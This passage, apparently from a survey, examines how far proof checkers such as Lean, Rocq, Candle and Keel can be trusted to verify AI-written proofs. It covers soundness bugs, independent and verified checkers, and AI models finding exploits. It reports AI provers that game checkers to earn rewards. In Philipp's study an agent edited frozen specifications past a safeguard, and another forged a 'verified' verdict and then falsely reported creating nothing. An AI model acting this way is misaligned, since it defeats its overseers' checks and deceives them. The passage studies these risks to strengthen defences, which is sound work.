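The comparison catches a solution that proves an easier theorem or redefines "prime" so that every number is prime. The second run through the kernel is necessary because a Lean file can execute programs while it compiles, and these can switch off the kernel's check or add a theorem without that check. Comparator repeats the check in a process where the solution's own code has never run. Comparator users were therefore not affected by a kernel bug, fixed in July 2026, that only code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit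 (Lean, 2026).

For questions that ask for an answer as well as a proof, Comparator lets the Challenge file leave a definition open for the solver to fill in. This is easy to abuse. If the file asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false, a solver can define the answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove in one step that the answer is equivalent to the hypothesis. Lean therefore requires an additional verifier, possibly a person, for such answers.

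*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Comparator to grade AI systems on 68 open conjectures from the collection of Paul Erdős's problems that Bloom runs. A system has to prove a conjecture or its negation, so it never has to define an answer. One problem asks for a number that must be 5, 6 or 7, so Adamczewski and Bloom turned it into three conjectures. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four systems scored 0%.

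Each AI system has full control of a container, an isolated environment without network access. It could alter its own copy of Lean or of the mathematical library Mathlib, but this would not affect the check, because only the text of its solution leaves the container. Comparator checks that text in a second container with an untouched copy of Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom permit only Lean's three standard axioms, which also excludes proofs that rely on compiled code.

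Someone who believes an accepted solution still has to trust several things:

- Lean's logic, since Carneiro's soundness proof does not directly cover Lean 4;
- the program that implements this logic in Lean's kernel;
- Comparator's own code for exporting and comparing;
- the sandbox, and the operating system and hardware beneath it;
- the statement in the Challenge file and the libraries it imports.

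Adamczewski and Bloom's statement that "an accepted proof is a proof" holds only if nothing on the list fails. On 28 July 2026, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a kernel bug that could also let a false proof past Comparator.

Comparator is also slow. Xin and colleagues compared it with their own service's verifier, which checks the statement and the axioms but skips the second run through the kernel. On 1,000 user requests, their verifier took less than a second at the median, and Comparator took 99 times as long. A single training step can produce thousands of candidate proofs, so a developer may reasonably use the faster check during training and save Comparator for results that people will rely on. But training could then reward tricks that only the second run would catch.

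### Independent checkers

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, emphasises in his presentation *The State of Lean* (2026) that users can export Lean's proofs and check them independently. Lean (2026) lists several programs that can check them besides the reference kernel, which is written in C++. Nanoda and nanobruijn are written in Rust, and Carneiro's Lean4Lean is written in Lean itself. De Moura puts nanoda at under 5,000 lines, which one person could read. Carneiro reports that Lean4Lean can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the reference kernel. Comparator can run nanoda as an additional check, and Lean's benchmark LeanEval uses both Comparator and nanoda.

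Carneiro argues for reimplementing a kernel from scratch because testing works best for common errors. Soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur in cases the developer never considered and so never tested. Another programmer may think of those cases.

How much a second checker helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose that each accepts one false proof in a thousand. The chance that both accept a given false proof is

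P(both accept) = P(the first accepts) × P(the second accepts, given that the first does).

Suppose each of two checkers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. That chance stays at one in a thousand if both have exactly the same bugs, so adding the second checker doesn't help.

Two checkers can accept the same false proof even if their programmers have never met, because some false proofs are harder to detect than others. Suppose that 1% of false proofs involve an especially complicated feature of the logic, and that each checker accepts one in ten of these and none of the rest. Each then accepts one false proof in a thousand overall. If their errors on the complicated proofs are independent, both accept one in a hundred of those, or one in 10,000 of all false proofs. That is a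 hundred times the one in a million given by multiplying their overall rates.

Two kernels are more likely to share an error when one is copied from the other. A programmer who ports a kernel from C++ to Rust line by line may remove errors specific to C++, but if the original lacks a necessary check, the port will lack it too. Writing new code doesn't entirely solve this, because the programmer still has to know the rules. Where the written theory has a gap, as Lean's does for inductive types, the programmer is likely to settle doubtful cases by looking at what the existing kernel does, and may copy an error as if it were a rule.

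A one-in-a-million chance of error is also less reassuring when an AI prover makes many attempts. If it submitted a million false proofs, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of passing, the probability that at least one would pass is about 63%.

Multiplying the checkers' small error probabilities works for random errors, but not against an adversary who searches for bugs. Anyone who knows one bug in each checker can try to build a proof that exploits both, and if this works, both checkers will accept it every time. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar submitted a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and it passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda. The Lean project describes the two bugs it exploited as unrelated, so the checkers' errors could have been statistically independent. Against an adversary, a second checker only adds the work of finding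 another bug and combining the two.

That work can still be considerable, and it has to be repeated after each repair. Kumar's proof passed a week-old version of nanoda, whose developers had fixed the bug by the time Lean announced its own. Lean's notes for the 10 August 2026 release list two kernel bugs that affected users of Comparator, and recommend also running an external checker such as nanoda. Independent checkers therefore seem to be very good protection against honest mistakes, and reasonable protection against a prover that searches for bugs if people keep the checkers up to date.

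### How much belongs in the kernel

Kumar's false proof also revived a disagreement about kernel design. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, Paulson grants that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and may have more, but he objects to how much Lean's kernel does. According to a commenter in a Hacker News discussion of the post, HOL Light's kernel has about 500 lines in a single file.

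Inductive types, such as lists and trees, illustrate the difference. Paulson explains in a paper on inductive definitions that Milner wrote a package for Edinburgh LCF that took a description of a data type, formulated definitions for it, and proved the theorems users need about it. Berghofer and Wenzel's *Inductive datatypes in HOL* describes a later package for Isabelle/HOL that also builds everything from definitions. If such a package has a bug, the kernel rejects its proof and the user gets no data type. Rocq and Lean instead treat inductive types as a basic part of the logic. Their kernels have to check which definitions are acceptable, so a bug in this code can make the system accept a proof of a falsehood. The bug that Kumar exploited was in Lean's code for handling inductive types, which Milner's approach keeps out of the kernel.

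Paulson (2026) argues in *Why not just use Lean?* that nobody needs proof objects, because Milner's protected type already guarantees that every theorem has a proof. He thinks it absurd to use tens of megabytes to store them. He also thinks they encourage large kernels, since only systems with proof objects seem to need everything in the kernel.

Commenters on Hacker News suggest two possible reasons why Lean's kernel does more than HOL Light's. HOL Light's kernel does almost no calculation, so evaluating a function takes a long chain of rule applications. HOL Light can discard each step once it is done, but a system that stored them all would have enormous proofs. Lean's kernel can evaluate the function itself, so the stored proof stays short. Some users of Lean and Rocq also want their proofs to contain programs they can run, which requires the kernel to support recursive functions.

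De Moura defended Lean in a postmortem, excerpted in Tildes' *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*. He described the fault as a programming error, not a flaw in Lean's theory. Lean's usual front end catches the error, so only a program that sent a definition straight to the kernel could trigger it. His team had a repair ready an hour after the fault was reported. Lean's developers also promise to invest in more checkers, so that users depend less on any one program.

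The distinction between theory and programming matters to someone who wonders whether Lean's rules are consistent, but it does little to reassure someone who has received a proof from an untrusted source, since a prover that searches for weaknesses can bypass the front end. De Moura's better argument is that proofs can be exported from Lean, but this doesn't require a large kernel. One commenter points out that HOL Light can also produce proof objects, which another system such as Isabelle can then check.

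Paulson seems to be right on the narrow question of kernel size. Code outside the kernel cannot create a false theorem, so moving a complicated feature out makes the system safer, though it also makes proofs longer and checking slower. The mathematician Floris van Doorn, writing on Lean Zulip (2025), believed that Lean's developers had not tried to make the kernel as small as possible, so some reduction may be easy. Changing the logic itself would be harder. Carneiro does not recommend changing Lean's typing rules, because any change would heavily burden the people who already use them.

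## Machine-checked proofs that a checker is correct

A proof checker is a program, so researchers can try to prove that it works. They define the checker's logic and the program itself in a proof assistant, then prove that the program never accepts a false statement. Researchers have built verified checkers this way for several logics. Their theorems differ in what they assume and in how close they come to describing the machine code that the processor runs.

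### HOL Light's logic and kernel

In 2006 John Harrison used HOL Light to study its own logic. *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic* (Abrahamsson, 2022) describes how he formalised the logic and its interpretation in sets, wrote an implementation as functions inside the logic, and proved the implementation sound. Gödel's theorem prevents HOL Light from proving its own logic consistent, so Harrison proved two related results. HOL Light can prove that its logic without the axiom of infinity is consistent. It can also prove the whole logic consistent if one adds an assumption that there is a larger universe of sets.

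Harrison's proof left out the rules for definitions, although a system that allowed a definition such as c = ¬c would be inconsistent. It also covered only the functions inside the logic, and no theorem connected them to the OCaml program that people run as HOL Light.

Ramana Kumar, Rob Arthan, Magnus Myreen and Scott Owens closed both gaps for the kernel in papers from 2014 and 2016. Working in HOL4, they added the rules for definitions and proved that everything derivable is true under the set-theoretic interpretation. HOL4 uses essentially the same logic, so this proof again needs an assumption that HOL4 cannot prove, such as the existence of a large enough universe of sets. They also proved that the kernel's functions follow the rules. They could then compile these functions to machine code with CakeML, an ML-like programming language whose compiler has been proved correct in HOL4.

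### Candle, from the rules to machine code

Users of a proof assistant run their own programs alongside its kernel, so proving the kernel correct does not cover the whole assistant. In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2022) extended the proof to a complete system, a clone of HOL Light that runs on CakeML. They proved, again in HOL4, that every statement the machine code exports as a theorem follows from the rules of higher-order logic.

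HOL Light's closest relative of modus ponens is a kernel function called EQ_MP, which takes the theorems φ ⇔ ψ and φ and returns the theorem ψ. It appears at five levels:

| Level | EQ_MP at this level | Theorem about this level |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | if φ ⇔ ψ and φ are true, ψ is true | none, since this is a definition |
| Rules | from φ ⇔ ψ and φ, derive ψ | whatever the rules derive is true |
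| Function in HOL4 | takes two theorems and returns a third | from derivable inputs it returns a derivable output |
| CakeML program | text that a synthesis tool generates from the function | it computes the same result as the function |
| Machine code | x86-64 instructions | they do only what the program allows, but may stop early if resources run out |

The harder part is the code that users add. In Milner's design only the kernel can create theorems, and the Candle team had to prove that this holds for every program a user might write. They call a value safe if every theorem in it is derivable and every formula is well formed. Code is safe if it never builds a theorem directly and never mentions the kernel's output channel. They proved, step by step through execution, that safe code given safe values produces only safe values. Most steps pass theorems around unchanged. When the code calls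 a kernel function, the earlier result by Kumar and colleagues applies.

The mathematical description of CakeML used in the proof keeps almost no information about types. The kernel function ASSUME takes a formula φ and returns the theorem that φ follows from φ. It is correct only if its input really is a formula, which the description doesn't guarantee. ASSUME therefore has an extra line that examines the input and does nothing with the result. This line forces a check in the mathematical description, but the compiler removes it, so it adds no running time.

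Candle compiles each command to machine code as the user enters it. The team proved only that the program handling these commands never reaches a point where CakeML's rules leave its behaviour undefined. They did not have to prove that it does what users want. Finally, they ran the compiler on the whole program inside HOL4, which produced the machine code and a proof that it came from that program. The compiler's correctness theorem extends what they had proved about the program to this machine code.

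The final theorem is about output, and any program can print "0 = 1" and label it a theorem. Candle therefore has a separate channel that only a kernel function can write to. This function prints a theorem and the definitions it depends on in an unambiguous but hard-to-read format. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, the channel's output goes to the same place as ordinary output unless the user edits a C file and rebuilds the system. Someone running an AI prover's script should probably make this change, because the script could otherwise print a convincing imitation of the kernel's output.

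Several things remain outside the proof:

- HOL4, which checked the proof, and the software HOL4 runs on;
- the definitions in the final theorem, which include the rules of higher-order logic, the function that prints theorems, and a mathematical model of the x86-64 processor;
- the assumption that the machine code was loaded into memory correctly;
- the C code that carries the output, the C compiler, Linux and the hardware;
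- the user's understanding of the printed theorem and its definitions.

The description of CakeML is not on the list because the final theorem doesn't mention it. An error in that description could not make the theorem false, because the proofs above and below it would still have to fit together. The theorem also needs no assumption about large universes of sets, because it concerns only what is derivable. Concluding that derivable statements are true does require that assumption.

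A correctness proof also weakens the case for keeping a kernel small, which is that each function added to an unverified kernel could contain a soundness bug. To prove that the sum of the list 5, 9, 1 is 15, HOL systems normally write 5 as Bit1 (Bit0 (Bit1 0)) and rewrite such expressions one step at a time. Abrahamsson and Myreen added a kernel function that uses the computer's own arithmetic instead, and proved that its answers follow from the logic's rules. In their tests, it was several orders of magnitude faster.

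In 2022, Candle could not yet fully replace HOL Light. It ran most of the scripts that HOL Light loads when it starts, but some files used OCaml features that CakeML lacked.

### Milawa's chain of checkers

Jared Davis's proof assistant Milawa was proved correct down to machine code several years before Candle. Its logic has recursive functions but no quantifiers and is much weaker than higher-order logic, so HOL4 can prove it sound without the extra assumption that Gödel's theorem can otherwise require. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Myreen and Davis proved in HOL4 that the logic is sound and that the kernel's 2,000 lines of Lisp follow it. They combined this with an earlier proof about a Lisp system of about 7,000 processor instructions (Myreen 2019, *Computational Reflection, Theorem Provers and Verification*). Together, the proofs show that Milawa prints only true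 theorems when it runs on this Lisp system.

Milawa also replaces its own checker. The simplest checker, A, accepts only proofs written out in tiny steps. Checker B accepts larger steps. Before B replaces it, A checks a proof that any formula B accepts could also be proved in A's tiny steps. B then checks a similar proof about C, and so on. The last checker is a full theorem prover that can search for proofs. According to Milawa's documentation, Davis used it to find the proofs about all the others.

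After Milawa first replaces its proof checker, it accepts a formula because a proof in small steps must exist, without checking that proof. Weaver's machine M could not make this inference within its own system. Milawa can because its kernel has a mechanism for it, which Myreen and Davis could justify in a stronger logic.

### Rocq and Lean

Kernels for type theories are harder to verify because they do more. The MetaCoq project, led by Matthieu Sozeau, has used Rocq to verify a type checker for a large part of Rocq's own logic. The project assumes that every calculation in the logic eventually ends. Gödel's theorem prevents Rocq from proving this about its whole logic. Abrahamsson explains that the verified part leaves out modules, which organise large developments, and a feature that lets one definition be used at several universe levels. Rocq's standard tool for turning verified functions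 into OCaml programs had faults, so Sozeau and colleagues wrote and verified another. Their proof covers the translation as far as a simple untyped language, but not the later steps to OCaml and machine code.

The correctness proof for Tobias Nipkow and Simon Roßkopf's Isabelle checker has a similar limit. They proved in Isabelle that the checker follows the rules of Isabelle's basic logic, but did not formalise what the rules mean. Unverified programs translate Isabelle's proofs into the checker's format and turn the checker into a runnable program.

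The corresponding project for Lean is Lean4Lean, whose correctness proof was at an early stage when Carneiro described it in 2024. He had proved only basic facts about the typing rules. For instance, a correctly typed term remains so when unused variables are added to its context or a variable is replaced by a term of the right type, and the type of any typed term is itself well formed. Unique typing, whose earlier proof contained an error, is still listed as a conjecture. Another conjecture is that two equal terms remain equal when unused variables are removed from their context. This isn't obvious, because the derivation of the equality may use a variable that appears in neither term.

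Inductive types were the largest gap. Carneiro's version of the theory has a rule that accepts any extra equalities the environment supplies, and inductive types are meant to be added through this rule. Without restrictions on the equalities, one could add 0 = 1. Carneiro had not finished specifying which equalities a definition may add, including for nested inductive types, so a soundness theorem for the whole checker could not be stated. The gap mattered because the false Collatz proof of July 2026 exploited the part of Lean's kernel that handles inductive types.

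### Certificates for solver answers

Much formal verification relies on solvers, programs that search automatically for a way to make a set of formulas true. A SAT solver does this for formulas built from "and", "or" and "not". If it finds a solution, anyone can check it by substituting the values. If it answers "unsatisfiable", there is no solution to check, so solvers can also write a certificate, which is a proof that no solution exists.

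Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, illustrates LRAT, a common certificate format, with four clauses that cannot all be true:

| Step | Clause | Hint | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x ∨ y | | given |
| 2 | x ∨ ¬y | | given |
| 3 | ¬x ∨ y | | given |
| 4 | ¬x ∨ ¬y | | given |
| 5 | x | 1, 2 | if x were false, clause 1 would make y true, and clause 2 would fail |
| 6 | empty | 5, 3, 4 | clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 makes y true, and clause 4 fails |

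The empty clause cannot be true, so step 6 completes the refutation. The hints list which clauses the checker should use and in what order. Because the checker never has to search, it can be small enough to verify.

SMT solvers, such as z3, also reason about numbers, functions and other mathematical objects. Verus, a tool for proving that Rust programs meet their specifications, depends on z3. Verus translates each claim about a program into queries and accepts the claim if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for all of them. An AI agent rewarded when Verus accepts its work could therefore earn the reward by exploiting a bug in z3. Philipp mentions earlier systems in which agents used an easier method, inserting an instruction to assume something false.

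### Checkers written by AI agents

In a November 2026 study, Philipp examined what assurance is possible if nobody reads the code or the proofs. AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote everything. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, which state what each checker must guarantee. The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust, while the specifications and their Rust versions came to about 5,100 lines.

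For each certificate format, agents first used Isabelle to write a specification, a checker, and a proof that the checker accepts a certificate only if the solver's answer is correct. Isabelle then generated a program from this checker. For every format except those for bit-vectors and floating-point numbers, other agents wrote a much faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification. After review, Philipp froze each specification, and software blocked the agents from changing it. A separate agent reran every test before new work was accepted, and each program came with a list of what users still had to trust.

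Verus had used z3 to verify the fast checkers, so they initially depended on the solver they were supposed to check. Philipp modified z3 to write certificates and collected all 3,726 queries that Verus had produced for 20 Rust packages, including the three fast checkers. The SMT checkers in Isabelle and Rust both accepted the certificates for 3,710 queries. The other 16 queries concerned bit-vectors, and the single Isabelle checker checked their certificates. A checker whose proof depends on Isabelle and not on Verus accepted every certificate, so the certification isn't circular even though the fast checkers helped certify themselves.

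A certificate shows that a query is unsatisfiable, but not that Verus translated the claim into that query correctly. The agents' software therefore also checked the last stage of the translation for every query. It did not check the earlier stages, which start from the Rust program, so these must be trusted. Philipp knows of three bugs in the earlier stages that let Verus accept false claims. In such cases z3 correctly reports that the query is unsatisfiable, so the certificate is correct even though the claim is false. He reports that none of the checkers uses the features that trigger these bugs.

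The other large test used answer-set programming, in which a user writes rules and a solver finds the collections of facts, called answer sets, that fit them. Researchers have used it to look for attacks on security protocols, where the absence of an answer set means that no attack of a given size exists. The solver clingo completed 15,693 runs for which it could write a proof, and both checkers accepted the proofs from 15,662 of them. The other 31 produced no valid proof. Some of the accepted proofs show that an answer is the best possible, which is as hard to check by eye as a claim that no answer exists.

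These results are good evidence that the checkers work on the problems they were built for, but weaker evidence that the method would work elsewhere. Of the 20 packages, nine are examples from Philipp's Verus tutorial, eight are examples an agent wrote to explore Verus's features, and the rest are the checkers. The answer-set problems come from the same families that the agents used for testing during development. Philipp says the figures don't estimate coverage for other people's code.

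### Errors in solvers, in other checkers and in the study itself

Philipp also used the verified checkers as a standard for testing other software, and found soundness errors in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. One of the checkers, drat-trim, reads a number with a leading zero in base eight. Given a file containing the clauses "8" and "-010", it read the second as "not 8", found a contradiction, and accepted a one-line proof. The clauses actually mean that the eighth variable is true and the tenth is false, so both can hold. Another checker, lrat-check, accepted an empty clause with no hints.

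The solver z3 gave wrong answers about finite sets, and clasp, the search program inside clingo, reported that a small program had no answer set when it had two. The solver Sundance ignored commands that withdraw an assumption, so if a file assumed x = 1, withdrew it and then assumed x = 2, Sundance proved that x = 1 and x = 2 are incompatible. Philipp's verified LRAT checker accepted the proof because it was correct for a problem with both assumptions, even though the file had withdrawn the first. A checker therefore has to read the original problem itself instead of relying on the solver's version.

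The agents made serious errors too. Four of six reviews of their formal description of Verus's intermediate language found faults, although the agents' own tests had all passed each time. One reviewer constructed a false claim that passed every check because two programs split the same unusual symbol into words differently. Philipp calls this episode the strongest evidence for his design. It is also evidence that the connection between components can be wrong even when the proofs about each component are correct.

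He then planted false results to see which safeguard would stop them. The verified checker rejected all five forged SAT certificates, but the software that supervised the agents had six gaps. One gap let agents edit a frozen specification with an ordinary shell command, although the software blocked the usual way of editing it. One AI attacker changed the function that prints the verdict, so that a hidden setting made it print "verified" for a rejected proof. The attacker stated in its final report that it had created nothing. Verus accepted the change because the printing code lay outside the proof. Candle's designers had included the printing of theorems in their proof, though in both systems some unverified code still carries the text to the screen.

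Philipp repaired the gaps, and the planted attacks then failed, but this shows only that the repairs work against those attacks. The safeguards run under the same operating-system account as the agents, so an agent could probably disable them if it tried. Nearly all the agents were also the same model, so a reviewer could miss the same errors as the agent whose work it reviewed. Proofs are less affected because Isabelle and Verus check them, but specifications and unverified file readers depend on the reviews. In the reader for bit-vector problems, the agents' original tests missed 15 of 18 deliberately introduced errors.

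### Keel, a checker inside Linux

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) verifies a checker for a setting in which attackers have a strong motive to forge proofs. Linux lets users load small programs into its core after an automatic analysis shows that they use memory safely. The analysis rejects some safe programs. For example, a program may write n bytes at the start of an 800-byte area and then up to 800 − n bytes after them. The total never exceeds 800, but the analysis considers the two numbers separately, so it treats a write ending at byte 1,600 as possible and rejects the program. Other researchers had proposed that users supply a proof in such cases and that a checker inside Linux verify it.

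Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs while formalising that checker, which is about 5,000 lines of C. Some of its proof steps accepted whatever conclusion the user supplied. The researchers forged certificates that would let unsafe programs through.

Keel, a replacement for an older checker, has a proof in Lean that it accepts a certificate only if the safety violation is impossible. It also has proofs that its C version follows the Lean version, frees all its memory, and finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. The proofs stop at C, so users have to trust the C compiler. They also have to trust the program that prints the C text, the descriptions of C and of Linux's functions, and the analysis that formulates the safety condition. In tests, Keel accepted every valid certificate that the old checker accepted, and 16 others, and was 1.3 times as fast.

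### Does verification only move the trust?

HOL4 checked the proof that Candle is correct, but nobody has verified HOL4 in the same way, and doing so would require another system to check that proof. If HOL4 were inconsistent, it could "prove" any checker correct, including a faulty one. The objection that trust has only moved from one checker to another is therefore correct but incomplete.

Verifying Candle in HOL4 moves trust from Candle to HOL4's check of Candle's correctness proof. An AI prover that sends proofs to Candle can search Candle for bugs indefinitely, but it can't influence that check, which took place before the prover submitted anything. For HOL4 to give false assurance, it would need a bug that happened both to affect this proof and to hide a real fault in Candle. That seems much less likely than a large unverified checker having a fault that a determined search can find.

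Trying to prove a checker correct is also useful to people who don't trust the proof assistant. Anyone can run the forged certificates that Cai and colleagues built, or give drat-trim the file with the leading zero, and see the wrong result, whether or not Lean and Isabelle are sound.

The first of these replies is weaker for Philipp's checkers, because the agents wrote the correctness proofs as well as the programs and could keep trying until Isabelle and Verus accepted them. An agent that found a soundness bug in Isabelle could use it to "verify" a faulty checker. Philipp's requirement of two checkers, verified with different tools, makes this harder for most certificates, but the agents could still exploit a bug in Isabelle's kernel, just as an AI prover could exploit one in Lean's.

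## Errors found in proof checkers, by search and in use

An AI prover can get a false theorem past Isabelle, Rocq or Lean only if the checker has a suitable bug and the prover finds it. Soundness bugs are common enough to make this a practical worry. HOL Light, Isabelle, Rocq and Mizar have all been unsound in at least one earlier version. For a long time, mostly developers and users found these bugs, but by 2026 AI models were finding them too.

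### Rocq's list of critical bugs

Lawrence Paulson published a survey of soundness errors in proof assistants in January 2026. Rocq's developers also record errors in their own system in *critical-bugs.md*, a public documentation file that covers releases since version 8.0. The edition for version 8.20 has 56 entries: 49 fixed bugs, six unfixed ones, and one fixed bug that probably nobody could have exploited. Most entries give the versions affected, the person who found the bug, an estimate of the risk, and whether the bug affected coqchk, a separate program that re-checks Rocq's compiled files.

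Nineteen of the 49 fixed bugs were in the code that evaluates terms to check whether they are equal. One evaluator failed to distinguish some constructors in types with more than 256 of them. Another could translate two different Rocq names into the same OCaml name, and so treated True and False as identical. The code for multiplying long integers was wrong on 32-bit computers. Errors like these support Paulson's objection to large kernels, because HOL Light's kernel does almost no calculation and so has little code of this kind.

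Some entries concern the rules rather than the program. Rocq accepts a recursive definition only if it passes a test meant to ensure that the recursion ends. One of Rocq's libraries assumed that equivalent propositions are equal, which is one of Lean's three standard axioms. For some time, nobody knew that this axiom was inconsistent with Rocq's test. A program that implemented both exactly as intended would still have let users prove a contradiction.

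Bugs also survived for years in a system that specialists used every day. A code change on 23 May 2006 introduced two bugs, which the developers fixed in October 2011 and January 2014. An error in the test for recursive definitions probably dates from version 5.10 and lasted until December 2008.

The following entries show how much the bugs differ:

| Error | Versions affected | Did coqchk have it too? | Developers' estimate of the risk |
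|---|---|---|---|
| The test for recursive definitions failed to renumber some variables | probably 5 to 8.1 | unknown | improbable by chance |
| Compiled files left out some limits on universes | 8.2 to 8.4 | no | could happen by mistake |
| Rocq treated built-in operations as equal to anything when comparing modules | 8.11 to 8.18 | yes | high if a module's type contains such an operation, otherwise low |
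| The report of a theorem's assumptions can omit that universe checking was off | 8.11 onwards, unfixed | no | moderate, but none for people who run coqchk |
| Rocq accepts wrong information about which names refer to the same thing | "a long time ago" onwards, unfixed | yes | low |

A second checker can catch errors such as the missing limits on universes. Like Lean, Rocq arranges its types in a series of universes and records which universe must be larger than which. Without these limits, users could define a type of all types that contains itself, and derive a contradiction. Rocq worked out the limits for certain modules but did not save them with the compiled file, so it could not enforce them when another file used the module. The developer Enrico Tassi found the omission when he ran coqchk on a large mathematical library. But coqchk also had the error about built-in operations, and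 it still has the one about names, so running it does not protect against either.

The developers' estimates of risk mostly concern accidents. One unfixed bug can corrupt the computer's memory. According to the file, it might occur by chance but would then almost certainly just crash Rocq, and anything worse would take a deliberate attack. Another requires a plugin or a compiled file that somebody has altered by hand. These estimates give a mathematician reasonable grounds not to worry, but they are much less reassuring about an AI prover rewarded for every accepted proof, because its search may resemble a deliberate attack more than an accident.

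### Why bug counts do not rank the systems

Nobody knows how many bugs remain in any of these programs, and the number found depends on how hard people have looked. Rocq's longer list therefore doesn't show that it is less reliable than a system with a shorter one. A commenter in RebelPotato's Hacker News thread makes this point by separating faults in the theory from faults in the implementation. The number of theory faults found depends on which features people use most, and the number of implementation faults found depends on how many people read the source code. Both numbers also depend heavily on how many users the system has.

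The commenter's example is Metamath, a system so simple that its verifiers do little more than substitute strings of symbols. The commenter still found soundness bugs in a couple of the major verifiers, and thinks they had survived because few people use Metamath and even fewer study its verifiers. These bugs don't refute the case for small kernels, since a small program is still easier to check, but they show that somebody has to check it.

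Developers also differ in what they count as an error. Rocq's list includes errors in coqchk, errors in the report of a theorem's assumptions, and bugs that require a specially altered file. A project that recorded only proofs of falsehood submitted as ordinary text would have a shorter list for the same program. Comparing the two lists would therefore make Rocq look worse because it keeps good records.

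The frequency of bugs is also weak evidence of how often they have spoiled anyone's work. In an older Isabelle mailing list thread with Schmalz and others, Paulson wrote that he had never seen a piece of work spoiled by a soundness bug in a theorem prover, but had seen many spoiled by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. This fits the Rocq developers' estimates. An honest user wants to prove something true and usually has an informal argument in mind, so their proof would run into a soundness bug only by coincidence. Paulson's experience is therefore good evidence about honest users, but it predates automatic systems that submit thousands of attempts and keep whatever passes.

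### Searches with AI models

In March 2026, Stérin tested how well an AI model could find bugs that let proof checkers accept a proof of falsehood. In about 72 hours, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced seven such proofs in Rocq, two in nanoda and one in Lean4Lean, but none in Lean's official kernel.

Stérin had given the model better hints from experts for Rocq than for Lean, which may partly explain the difference between seven and zero. A detailed public list of past bugs is also a useful place to start a search. The experiment is much better evidence that a model can find soundness bugs in three days than that one kernel is sounder than another.

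A search that finds no bugs doesn't show that there are none. Suppose that a kernel has three bugs and that a search has a 30% chance of finding each, independently. The chance that it finds none is 0.7³, or about 34%. A search of Lean's kernel probably missed at least one bug in this way, because within five months its developers had fixed several soundness bugs, at least one of which was probably already there in March.

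Patrick Hulin found one of the Lean bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and Lean (2026) released a fix on 22 July. The bug concerned opaque definitions, which the kernel never unfolds. The kernel must still check that their contents have no free variables, and it failed to do so. Lean describes the fix as a guard against such variables. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the developers did not think the bug gave attackers any new ability.

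Trail of Bits, a security company, found a fault outside Lean's kernel while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. The fault was in a low-level function that extracts part of a string, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. To demonstrate it, the company published a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, with Lean's check marks beside it. The proof relied on compiled code, whose results the kernel accepts without checking, so the error in an ordinary library function let Lean accept an invalid proof. The first test release of version 4.34.0 contains the repair.

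The consequences for someone who checks AI-written proofs differ from one fault to another:

| Fault | Found by | Repair | Could it get past Comparator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel did not reject free variables in opaque definitions | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 July 2026 | no |
| Kernel did not check some arguments in nested inductive types | Ramana Kumar | 28 July 2026 | yes |
| Library function for strings gave wrong results | Trail of Bits, with GPT-5.6 | version 4.34.0 | not if only the three standard axioms are permitted |

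Comparator therefore protects against two of these faults, but its users also needed a second kernel to protect against the fault in nested inductive types.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

A bug found in one checker may also be present in others. To test for this, the Lean developer Joachim Breitner launched the public Kernel Arena in January 2026. It runs every available Lean checker on the same files of exported proofs, some valid and some invalid, and publishes the results. Breitner explains in the launch discussion (*Lean Kernel Arena*, 2026) that the tests cover only the checkers. Jason Rute suggested adding files that try to trick the rest of the system, for example by removing the theorem they were supposed to prove, but Breitner preferred to keep the two problems separate.

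Breitner soon had to decide what counts as an error. At the launch, nanoda accepted a "theorem" whose statement was not a proposition. Nobody could have used this to prove a falsehood, but the official kernel rejects such theorems, and Breitner had little else to use as a specification. About half an hour after the question came up, nanoda's author, Chris Bailey, announced that he had added the check. In February, Breitner reported that writing the tests had already helped uncover faults in both serious external checkers, nanoda and Lean4Lean. He also wrote a small kernel of his own and promised a drink to anyone who found a hole in it, because each one would reveal a missing test.

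Some of the tests come from bugs in the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *always-decline* describes one in the code that replaces a defined constant with its definition. This replacement fails if the constant has the wrong number of universe levels, but the code did not handle that failure, and the kernel, which is written in C++, corrupted its own memory. The test checks that the official kernel, and any other kernel that follows its logic closely, now handles the failure correctly.

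By late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena had 97 invalid proofs and 36 entries, including checkers that enthusiasts had written in COBOL, Fortran and TeX. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97 proofs. In total, 27 entries accepted none of them, although several of these crashed, ran out of time or declined to answer on some files. The other nine each accepted between one and six.

Together, these nine checkers wrongly accepted an invalid proof 29 times, and 16 of those errors were on five files, all of which test nested inductive types. Six checkers accepted the same invalid file. Some of the six are variants of one another, so these do not count as six separate mistakes. Even so, the overlap is good evidence that different checkers fail on the same difficult feature, so their errors are not independent.

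The official kernel's perfect score is limited evidence that it is correct, because its developers have already fixed the faults behind many of the tests, and the Arena cannot test for a bug that nobody has thought of. The tests are more informative for a new checker, because they show whether its author has repeated other people's mistakes. Another 30 files have no expected result. They cover corner cases that aren't known to affect soundness, and the checkers disagree about many of them. Some of these disagreements will have no right answer until somebody writes a complete specification of Lean's rules.

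### False proofs that passed

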